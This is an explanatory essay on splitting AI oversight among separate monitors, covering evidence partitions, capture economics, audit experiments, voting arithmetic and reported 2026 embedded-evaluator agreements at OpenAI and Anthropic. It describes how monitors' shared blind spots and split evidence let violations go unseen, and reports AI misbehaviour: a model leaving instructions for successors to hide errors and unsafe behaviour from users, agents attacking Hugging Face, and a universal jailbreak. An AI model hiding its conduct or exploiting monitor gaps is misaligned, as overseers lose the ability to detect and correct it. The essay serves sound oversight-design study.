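# Dividing the Oversight of AI Systems Among Separate Monitors

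## What does it mean to divide the oversight of an AI system?

Overseeing an AI system means checking whether the system and the company that built it follow the rules that apply to them. *Independent Oversight*, a short entry from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes the usual arrangement, in which an external group reviews the development and use of AI systems to make sure they comply with laws, regulations or standards. A government or company can give the whole job to one body with access to everything, or divide it among several bodies that see different things, answer to different people and perhaps never communicate with each other.

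The choice matters most for AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines these as language models inside software that lets them plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. One task by one agent can leave traces in the log of what the model wrote, the network records of the company whose machines ran it, and the database whose personal records it opened. Different organisations may hold those traces.

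### Three monitors and their terms

A monitor is a person, organization or program assigned to find and report violations. A violation is conduct by the AI system or its developer that monitors are meant to catch, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment or a developer keeping data it had promised to delete. A monitor's evidence stream consists of the records it can access.

Suppose that a company runs a large number of AI agents and that three monitors watch them.

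| Monitor | Evidence stream | Out of its view |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Transcripts: the agents' instructions, what they wrote, which tools they called | Traffic between machines; the privacy authority's records |
| Cloud provider, which rents out the machines | Network and computing logs: how much computing ran, which addresses exchanged data | The text of the agents' work; the contents of files |
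| Privacy authority | Records of the personal data that agents opened or copied, and for what stated purpose | Transcripts; where a file went afterwards |

The example is invented, but streams like these are realistic. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what computing providers could do for regulators, notes that providers already store technical data on large jobs for billing and managing their machines. They could probably use this data to distinguish training a large model from running one at scale, and to measure how much computing each consumed. For the third stream, *AudAgent* (2025) presents a tool that lets users audit how their agents handle data while the agents are working.

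When a case looks like a violation, the monitor raises a flag, which is a yes-or-no signal. A miss is a violation that the monitor does not flag, and a false alarm is an innocent case that it does. In this example, each of the three monitors catches 60 of every 100 violations, misses the other 40, and raises false alarms on 10 of every 100 innocent cases. These rates are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not measurements of real monitors. The value of having three monitors depends largely on whether they miss the same 40 violations or different ones, which these rates do not determine.

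Separation is any rule or practice that keeps monitors from exchanging evidence, conclusions or both. Pooling, its opposite, combines several evidence streams so that one judgement is based on all of them. Intelligence agencies call this information fusion. Counting votes is not pooling in this sense. If the three monitors send their flags to an office that acts when it receives any two, the office combines their verdicts without combining the evidence behind them.

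### Duplicated and divided oversight

Oversight is divided when each monitor sees only part of the system, and duplicated when each sees all of it. The two arrangements serve different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors can confirm claims about safety, add independence of method and supplement expertise. Confirming a claim means checking much the same records again, while supplementing expertise more often means giving a specialist the part of the system that generalists cannot judge. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) allows for both arrangements when several supervisors, human or AI, vet an agent's proposed actions during a test. The supervisors may take up complementary concerns, or examine the same concern with different models, evidence sources or methods.

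How much an extra monitor can add has an exact answer if one asks only what the monitors can tell apart. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes an observer by its partition: the sorting of all possible situations into classes within which everything looks the same to that observer. For a group of observers the partitions overlay one another. Two situations *s* and *s′* stay indistinguishable to the group only if they are indistinguishable to every member:

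*s* ≡ *s′* for the group if and only if *s* ≡ᵢ *s′* for every monitor *i*.

An added monitor therefore improves the group's ability to tell situations apart exactly when it distinguishes at least two situations that none of the earlier monitors can. Suppose an agent may or may not send a file out of the company, and the file may or may not contain personal data, which makes four possible situations. The cloud provider can see from its logs whether the file left but not what was in it, so it sorts the four situations into two classes. The privacy authority knows whether the agent copied personal data into the file but not where the file went, so it sorts them into two different classes. Combining the two partitions distinguishes all four situations. As Mahran writes, "Two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor," so adding a second provider with a copy of the same logs would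 change nothing.

Duplication can still help, because the criterion covers only the distinctions a monitor is able to draw, not its lapses of attention. A second reader of the same transcript may catch what the first overlooked, and two readers with different training may draw different distinctions from the same pages.

Real arrangements tend to mix the two forms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) discusses an AI system that helps to assess job applicants. A hiring manager decides for each applicant whether the system is fit to use, with a tool that warns of poor audio and faulty transcription. A technician watches aggregate fairness measures for the whole system, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfairness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compartmentalization" for having different auditors learn about and assess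 different aspects of an AI company's operations. It also proposes a lead auditor who pools the specialists' evidence and takes responsibility for the whole audit.

### What can be divided

Calling monitors "independent" or "separate" conflates four things that can each vary without the others: what the monitors see, what they may tell one another, who appoints and pays them, and what actions they may order.

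One way to divide oversight is to give each role the information it needs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that users see an agent's consequential steps and current state, while developers see detailed trajectories and errors. Auditors would see information such as policy versions, the scope of the agent's credentials and any overrides. A person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the remedy. The aim is to keep enough of a record for an audit while limiting it to protect privacy.

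Even a monitor with broad coverage is likely to miss something over a long task. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99% of the pathways by which an agent can have an effect. If the agent takes *n* independent actions, the chance that at least one falls outside the monitor's coverage is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 actions and over 99% for 500. Real actions are not independent, so the formula overstates the chance for an agent that keeps using the same few tools and understates it for one that searches for unmonitored pathways.

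Monitors who see different information are still not fully separate if they all depend on the developer for their appointment or pay. In the example, the evaluator may work under contract to the developer, and the cloud provider earns money from the customer it monitors; only the privacy authority gets its budget from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues hold that an auditor's payment should not depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because the auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on a favourable result. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

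The power to give orders can be split even when everyone sees everything. Mohsen and Naumov (2026) study this case in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. In one example, six factories stand around three lakes, each lake borders four of them, and the factories take turns choosing which neighbouring lake receives their waste. The fish in a lake die only if all four of its factories choose it. If one AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can save all the fish by sending one load to each lake, because no lake can then receive more than three loads. So if fish die, each of the two agents could have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov call an arrangement "peer *k*-oversight" if, before any harm occurs, at least *k* agents each had a strategy at some point that would have prevented it. They prove that if any division of control achieves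 this, a division among just *k* agents does too. The agents in the model keep no secrets from one another, so the protection comes entirely from dividing power.

### Finding violations and stopping them

The power to give orders also separates control from oversight. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for operational measures, taken before or during a system's operation, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for review after the event, or for work on policy and governance, that provides detection, remedy and incentives to do better. Oversight meant to prevent harm needs some means of control. *The Two Boundaries* draws a sharper line, under which a monitor with the authority and the mechanism to block an action is no longer a monitor. In practice the roles can overlap, since a cloud provider can both keep the logs and switch off the machines.

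The European Union's AI Act treats oversight and record-keeping as separate duties. As quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use, and Article 12 requires that the system automatically records events. A company that keeps perfect logs has therefore met only the Article 12 requirement.

How separately monitors can work depends on how quickly they must act. An agent about to damage a live system has to be stopped at once, so Lu wants the design to specify when activity must stop without waiting for the supervisors to agree. In a review of last month's records, each monitor can finish its own work before the monitors pool their findings. Most choices about separation and pooling arise in this slower kind of oversight.

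### Degrees of silence

"The monitors may not communicate" can mean at least three things. Under the weakest restriction, they exchange nothing until each has judged, and may then share everything. Lu's supervisors can work this way, assessing a proposed action separately before they compare findings. Judging separately stops one supervisor's opinion from influencing another's, but Lu warns that agreement alone does not establish safety, because the supervisors may have relied on the same incorrect information.

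A stricter rule lets monitors share their conclusions but not their raw records. The evaluator may learn that the privacy authority has flagged an agent, but may not open the authority's file. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a related arrangement in which a provider often keeps its records to itself and gives the state information only when existing law requires it, for instance in response to a warrant. Under the strictest rule, the monitors share nothing, so when all three flag the same agent, nobody can see that the flags concern the same one.

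Monitors are sometimes cut off from one another without anyone having chosen it. Reid and colleagues observe that when agents from several organisations interact, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can reach, and that in open environments no central authority governs the whole. The evidence starts out scattered across the organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations to whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents' work. That is sensible, but the operator may well be one of the parties under oversight.

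### The conflict between independence and sight

Each barrier between the monitors protects the independence of their judgements or the safety of their files, and often both. An evaluator who has not read the cloud provider's conclusions cannot inherit the provider's mistakes, and a developer that wins over one monitor still has to win over the others. Transcripts can contain confidences, and privacy records are sensitive by definition, so a thief or a prying official who gets into one monitor's archive should find only one stream of records there.

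The same barriers hide any violation whose evidence is split between monitors. The provider sees a file leave the company, which is routine. The privacy authority sees an agent copy personal data for a task that permits it. Only someone who holds both records can tell that the personal data left the company. Lu gives a case in which an agent uploads a message to a shared package service, which stores ready-made software, and so opens a channel to agents that were supposed to work separately from it. If one monitor holds the sender's records and another the receiver's, each may see only an ordinary use of the service. More careful monitors would not help much, because each record looks innocent on its own. Someone has to compare the records, which gives up some of the independence and safety that the barriers were meant to protect.

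## Who oversees frontier AI today, and who decides what they see?

Several bodies oversee frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, without a single plan. Government institutes test models by agreement with the companies. EU and California officials can demand certain documents by law. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began to bring outside research organisations into their offices. These monitors differ most in how they get their evidence. Some can compel a developer to produce records, while others see what the developer agrees to show.

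| Monitor | What it sees | Source of its access | What it may pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models before and after release, sometimes without the usual safeguards | Voluntary agreement with the developer | Vulnerability reports to the developer; some public findings |
| EU AI Office | Documents and, if those do not suffice, the model itself | The EU's AI Act | Relevant facts to national authorities, in confidence |
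| Fundamental-rights bodies in EU countries | Documentation on certain high-risk systems | The AI Act | Information to other authorities, in confidence |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of developers' own risk assessments | State law | Incident reports to the governor, legislature and other agencies |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Selected models, data, records and staff, which differ by assessor | OpenAI | Findings to the public, after OpenAI's redactions |
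| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Anthropic | Findings to the public, after narrower redactions |

### Testing by invitation, documents by law

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) were testing OpenAI's systems at the company's invitation well before the embedded programme began. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both agreements as voluntary. Such testing can produce good results. A CAISI team with early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, found two security flaws that at first looked harmless because other protections stood in the way. The team then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent itself, and this succeeded about half the time. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI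 and UK AISI*, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and it gave UK AISI internal policy documents and versions of its models without some of the usual protections.

Evaluators who have access only by invitation may be unable to check a developer's final fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

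European law instead lets regulators compel providers to cooperate. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a model's provider and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself, possibly with access to its source code. Since August 2026 it can also fine providers that refuse. National market surveillance authorities supervise many of the products that companies build on these models. If an authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information it considers relevant.

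Article 77 adds the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under the text adopted in 2024, these bodies can demand any documentation that the Act requires for certain high-risk systems if they need it for their mandate. They must tell the market surveillance authority about each request. If the documents do not settle whether someone has infringed a right, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test. In November 2025, the Commission proposed requiring them to get the documents through the market surveillance authority too, which would give one monitor control over another's access.

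Article 78 requires all these authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it once they no longer need it. It does not affect their duties to exchange information and circulate warnings. European authorities may therefore pool evidence, but they must justify each request, and an authority that does not suspect anything cannot do so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on what developers report about themselves. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors, but the act does not itself require an outside audit. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models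 they use internally. The office may share incident reports with other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests.

A state can also seek evidence by suing an AI company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control, including the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the software company Hugging Face in July. A court can order a defendant to hand over records, so a lawsuit may uncover evidence that an invited evaluator never sees, though usually long after the event.

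### The September pledge

Embedded assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), starting with the limits of testing a finished product. A model can do damage during internal use, long before the company releases it. Much also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. An outsider who receives the final version shortly before release can't examine the internal use or the procedures.

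Developers also had final approval over what earlier reviews published. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its text. METR reported that it changed no conclusion as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It also cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

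In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI laboratories. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, committed on 12 September to do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, and critics have since held him to that promise.

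Six days after the pledge, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among them, signed an open letter on what such access should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

- Evaluators should have no owner, governor or significant business partner among the frontier developers, and should accept no payment that depends on their findings.
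- Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise, and should allow and encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, subject to a time-limited redaction process on a few grounds, and to speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should survive such conclusions.
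- Access should match that of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor's role therefore depends on the company remaining willing to take part.

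### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI promises each assessor some of the internal resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training). Each assessor's access depends on its task.

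Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. OpenAI breaks the work into four claims for Apollo to assess: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo had argued for this format in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. Such claims give the public something definite to hold the company to, but they also limit the search, because the agreement does not cover dangers that nobody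 has turned into a claim.

Overseers have reason to examine how models are trained. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user. According to the same article, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, results of training runs with the available reasoning traces and rewards, and the ability to query intermediate checkpoints.

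METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR is to look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed run. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement on a stress test of the monitors. However, Mother Jones points out that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

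Transluce will examine the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training, looking for gaps and possible improvements. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, will analyse models during training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's staff, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly declined. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a team that works mainly for the developer's researchers is closer to a specialist supplier than to a monitor.

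### Staff, redactions and comparisons

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed account of what an assessor may do. Its access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

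Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell the team. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. How much this protects the reader depends on how specifically Apollo can describe what OpenAI would not confirm.

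The accounts of the agreements by Boise State Public Radio, ITPro and Mother Jones mention no right for the four assessors to show one another unpublished work. Each assessor holds confidential information under its own agreement, so it would presumably need OpenAI's consent to do so. Once the reports are public, METR and Apollo can read each other's, but OpenAI may have removed evidence from them. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on differing conclusions would cover at least a comparison of verdicts.

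### Was the pledge kept?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She objects to these limits because employees tell an outside researcher what the researcher has missed. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and sets very different terms for each organisation. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the investigations but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. He finds it telling that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the September pledge.

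OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get deep access to the tools and models most relevant to the safety claims in question. The company also says that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the list and can obtain statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally.

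The critics are right on the plain meaning of the words. An employee does not need permission for each colleague and can read the company's chat. The point about standards has more merit, since the industry has little experience with embedding. But the AI Evaluator Forum had already pointed in September to AEF-1, a published set of terms for credible evaluations that METR and others had begun to adopt. OpenAI could have started from those terms and explained where it departed from them.

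Anthropic's programme shows that wider access is possible. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can dispute these redactions in public without revealing the redacted content. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI, by contrast, gives Apollo a list of people.

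METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic is building three tiers. At the lowest, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. At the middle tier, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, again subject to redactions that they can challenge. A Reuters story carried by NDTV had reported days earlier that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic apparently loosened its terms during the negotiations. In both programmes, though, the developer chooses which evaluators take part.

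### Three dismissals

A few weeks before OpenAI announced its assessors, it fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals in early October, but the reason for them is disputed. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, cited people familiar with the matter who said the company had parted with the three for allegedly sharing confidential information with a third-party AI safety organisation. OpenAI said at the time that the misconduct went beyond such sharing.

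Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He adds that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real cause was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and the three researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

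Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints OpenAI's statement of 9 October, in which the company says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI says the breach of trust went beyond what their letter covers, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It has not made public what the three did, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

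For oversight, the allegation's effect on other employees may matter as much as its truth. Wang wrote that everyone still at the company was being told they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups. If colleagues believe her, they will tell an assessor less, whatever the agreement allows. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators protected from retaliation, but its letter does not extend that protection to the employees who talk to them. California's law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or superiors within the company, but it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

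### Dividing information to prevent capture

Capture means that a monitor comes to serve the party it oversees, which can happen without a bribe. An evaluator who hopes for another four months inside the company has a reason to phrase an unwelcome finding gently, and may not notice doing so. One traditional remedy is to divide the job among several monitors, in the hope that they will be harder to win over than one.

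*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) works out when this hope is justified. In its economic model, a firm profits from keeping facts hidden, and a regulator who discovers some of those facts can take payment from the firm to stay silent. The system's designer, who acts for the public, must therefore pay the regulator at least as much for an honest report as the firm would pay for silence. The model compares the cost of keeping one fully informed regulator honest with the cost of keeping two regulators honest when each sees only part of the facts.

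In a simplified example with invented numbers, two records could each damage the firm. The firm gains 100 if both stay hidden, 20 if one comes out and nothing if both do. A single monitor who has found both can charge the firm up to 100 for silence, so the reward for honesty must be 100.

If each record goes to a different monitor, each monitor finds its record 60% of the time and doesn't know whether the other has succeeded. Suppose one monitor has found its record and expects the other to be honest. If the other has found nothing, the first monitor's silence is worth 80 to the firm, which keeps 100 instead of 20. If the other has found its record, that record will come out anyway, and silence is worth only 20. The monitor can ask for 80, which the firm will pay only if the other has found nothing, for an expected payment of 0.4 × 80 = 32. Or it can ask for 20, which the firm will always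 pay. A reward of 32 is therefore enough to keep each monitor honest. Two rewards cost 64, compared with 100 for the single monitor.

Laffont and Martimort attribute the benefit of separation to this ignorance. Each regulator has to bargain with the firm without knowing what the other knows, and such bargains often fail. If the two regulators share what they know and negotiate together, they can again charge 100, and the benefit disappears. This is a reason, apart from privacy, to keep monitors from sharing information.

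The benefit of separation also depends on whether each record reveals a violation by itself. Suppose neither does, as when one record shows that a file left a company and the other shows that somebody had copied personal data into it. The firm now keeps its 100 unless both records come out, so it needs to silence only one monitor. If a monitor has found one record, its silence is worth 100 to the firm when the other monitor has found the second record and nothing otherwise, so the expected price is 0.6 × 100 = 60. Keeping both monitors honest therefore costs 120, more than the 100 required for a single monitor. Separation protects best against violations that each monitor can recognise alone, and it can make capture easier when only the combined evidence reveals a violation.

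### What changed the auditors in Gujarat

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide evidence on what keeps outside auditors honest. Certain polluting plants there must commission a yearly audit and submit it to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. The researchers picked 233 plants at random for a new arrangement, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The other 240 stayed under the old arrangement. Independent engineers then returned to some plants and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

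Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, while the repeated measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The improvement held when the researchers compared reports by the same auditors under both arrangements, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

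Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment and repeated measurement. Its findings also apply only imperfectly to AI. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading in an afternoon and compare it with a legal limit, whereas deciding whether a training run gave a model an incentive to deceive takes judgement, and honest teams may disagree. But the first thing the experiment changed in Gujarat was that audited companies chose their own auditors, as frontier AI companies do now.

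*Outsider Oversight* proposes letting a regulator choose AI auditors, or paying them from a central fund. These proposals would bring in two of the Gujarat reforms. Repeating the measurements may be harder to arrange. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly different questions, which brings in more expertise but leaves few findings that a second team will check. Apollo and METR both study misbehaviour during training, so they could check some of each other's work if they study some of the same models and OpenAI lets them exchange results. UK AISI could also rerun a random sample of an embedded assessor's tests if the developer gave it the same model.

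### Several monitors with one gatekeeper

In Laffont and Martimort's model, the firm can try to buy a regulator's silence, but it cannot control what the regulator can find. OpenAI has considerable control over what its monitors can find. It approves the models, the periods and many of the people, and it can withhold information for reasons that outsiders will struggle to verify. In the numerical example, a developer with that power could lower each monitor's chance of finding its record from 60% to 10%. The developer would then rarely need to buy a monitor's silence, and adding a third or fourth monitor under the same terms would change little.

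Monitors who all depend on the same developer for access are separate from one another, but they are not independent in the sense that the theory requires. Their incentives have a common source, since each knows that the same company decides on the next access agreement. Their errors might still be statistically independent, which is a different property.

That dependence has limits. Apollo can tell the public what it was unable to assess, and METR can contest Anthropic's redactions, so others may find out when a developer withholds access or information. METR also works at both companies and would still have access to one if the other shut it out. These protections are real, but they rely on embarrassment, and a company under enough commercial pressure may decide to accept some embarrassment.

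The EU's AI Office comes closer to the kind of monitor assumed in the theoretical model, because it can demand documents and examine an AI model even if the provider disliked its last report. A court hearing California's case also comes closer. Neither has staff working alongside the people who train the models, and officials who don't know what to ask for can use their powers only clumsily. An assessor assigned and paid by a public authority, with a legal right of entry, would have both independent access and close contact with developers. None of the assessors now at OpenAI or Anthropic works on those terms.

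## How much does another independent monitor add?

The three monitors in the opening example each catch 60% of violations and raise false alarms on 10% of innocent cases. If their errors are independent, simple arithmetic gives their combined rates under any given rule for combining flags. How often real monitors fail together has to be measured, and most of the evidence is discouraging.

### Three rules for combining flags

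Assume for now that the monitors' errors are independent, so that one monitor's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely. Assume also that each monitor can recognise a violation from its own records. (Violations that only the combined records reveal come in the next section.)

Suppose an office investigates whenever any of the three monitors flags a case. A violation escapes only if all three miss it, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the office catches 93.6% of violations. But this rule also produces many false alarms. The probability that no monitor flags an innocent case is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the office needlessly investigates 27.1% of innocent cases.

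If the office waits for at least two flags, it catches 64.8% of violations. Exactly two monitors can flag a violation in three ways, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. All three flag it with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The same calculation for innocent cases gives 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the office investigates 2.8% of them. If it requires all three flags, it catches 21.6% of violations and investigates 0.1% of innocent cases.

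A majority of three is therefore barely better than one monitor at catching violations (64.8% against 60%). Its main benefit is fewer false alarms, which fall from 10% to 2.8%. An office can use both rules, opening an inquiry on one flag but suspending an agent only on two, because a needless inquiry does much less harm than a needless suspension.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The two-flag rule is a small case of a result published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the result for voters choosing between two answers. If each voter is independently right with the same probability above one half, the chance that a majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. The increase can be slow. If independent monitors each catch 60% of violations, a majority of five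 catches 68%, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Monitors must meet the condition of being right more than half the time on violations and on innocent cases separately. Where violations are rare, a monitor that never flags anything is almost always right, even though it catches no violations.

When each monitor catches fewer than half of violations, the theorem works in reverse, and adding monitors makes a majority vote less reliable. If each monitor catches 40%, a majority of three catches only 35.2%. The any-flag rule still improves on a single monitor, catching 1 − 0.6³ = 78.4%. Majority voting therefore suits violations that most monitors would notice. When a developer or an AI system has hidden something well, only one monitor may flag it, and a majority rule would ignore that flag.

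### A blind spot in common

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Suppose all three monitors use the developer's list of running agents to decide which records to check. All three will miss any agent that isn't on the list. If unlisted agents commit 20% of violations and each monitor still misses 40% overall, each must miss 25% of violations by listed agents, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. If the monitors miss those violations independently, the chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ = 0.2125, or 21.3% instead of 6.4%. Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each still misses 40%.

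| Flags needed | Violations caught, independent errors | Violations caught, shared blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 93.6% | 78.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 64.8% | 67.5% | 2.8% |
| All three | 21.6% | 33.8% | 0.1% |

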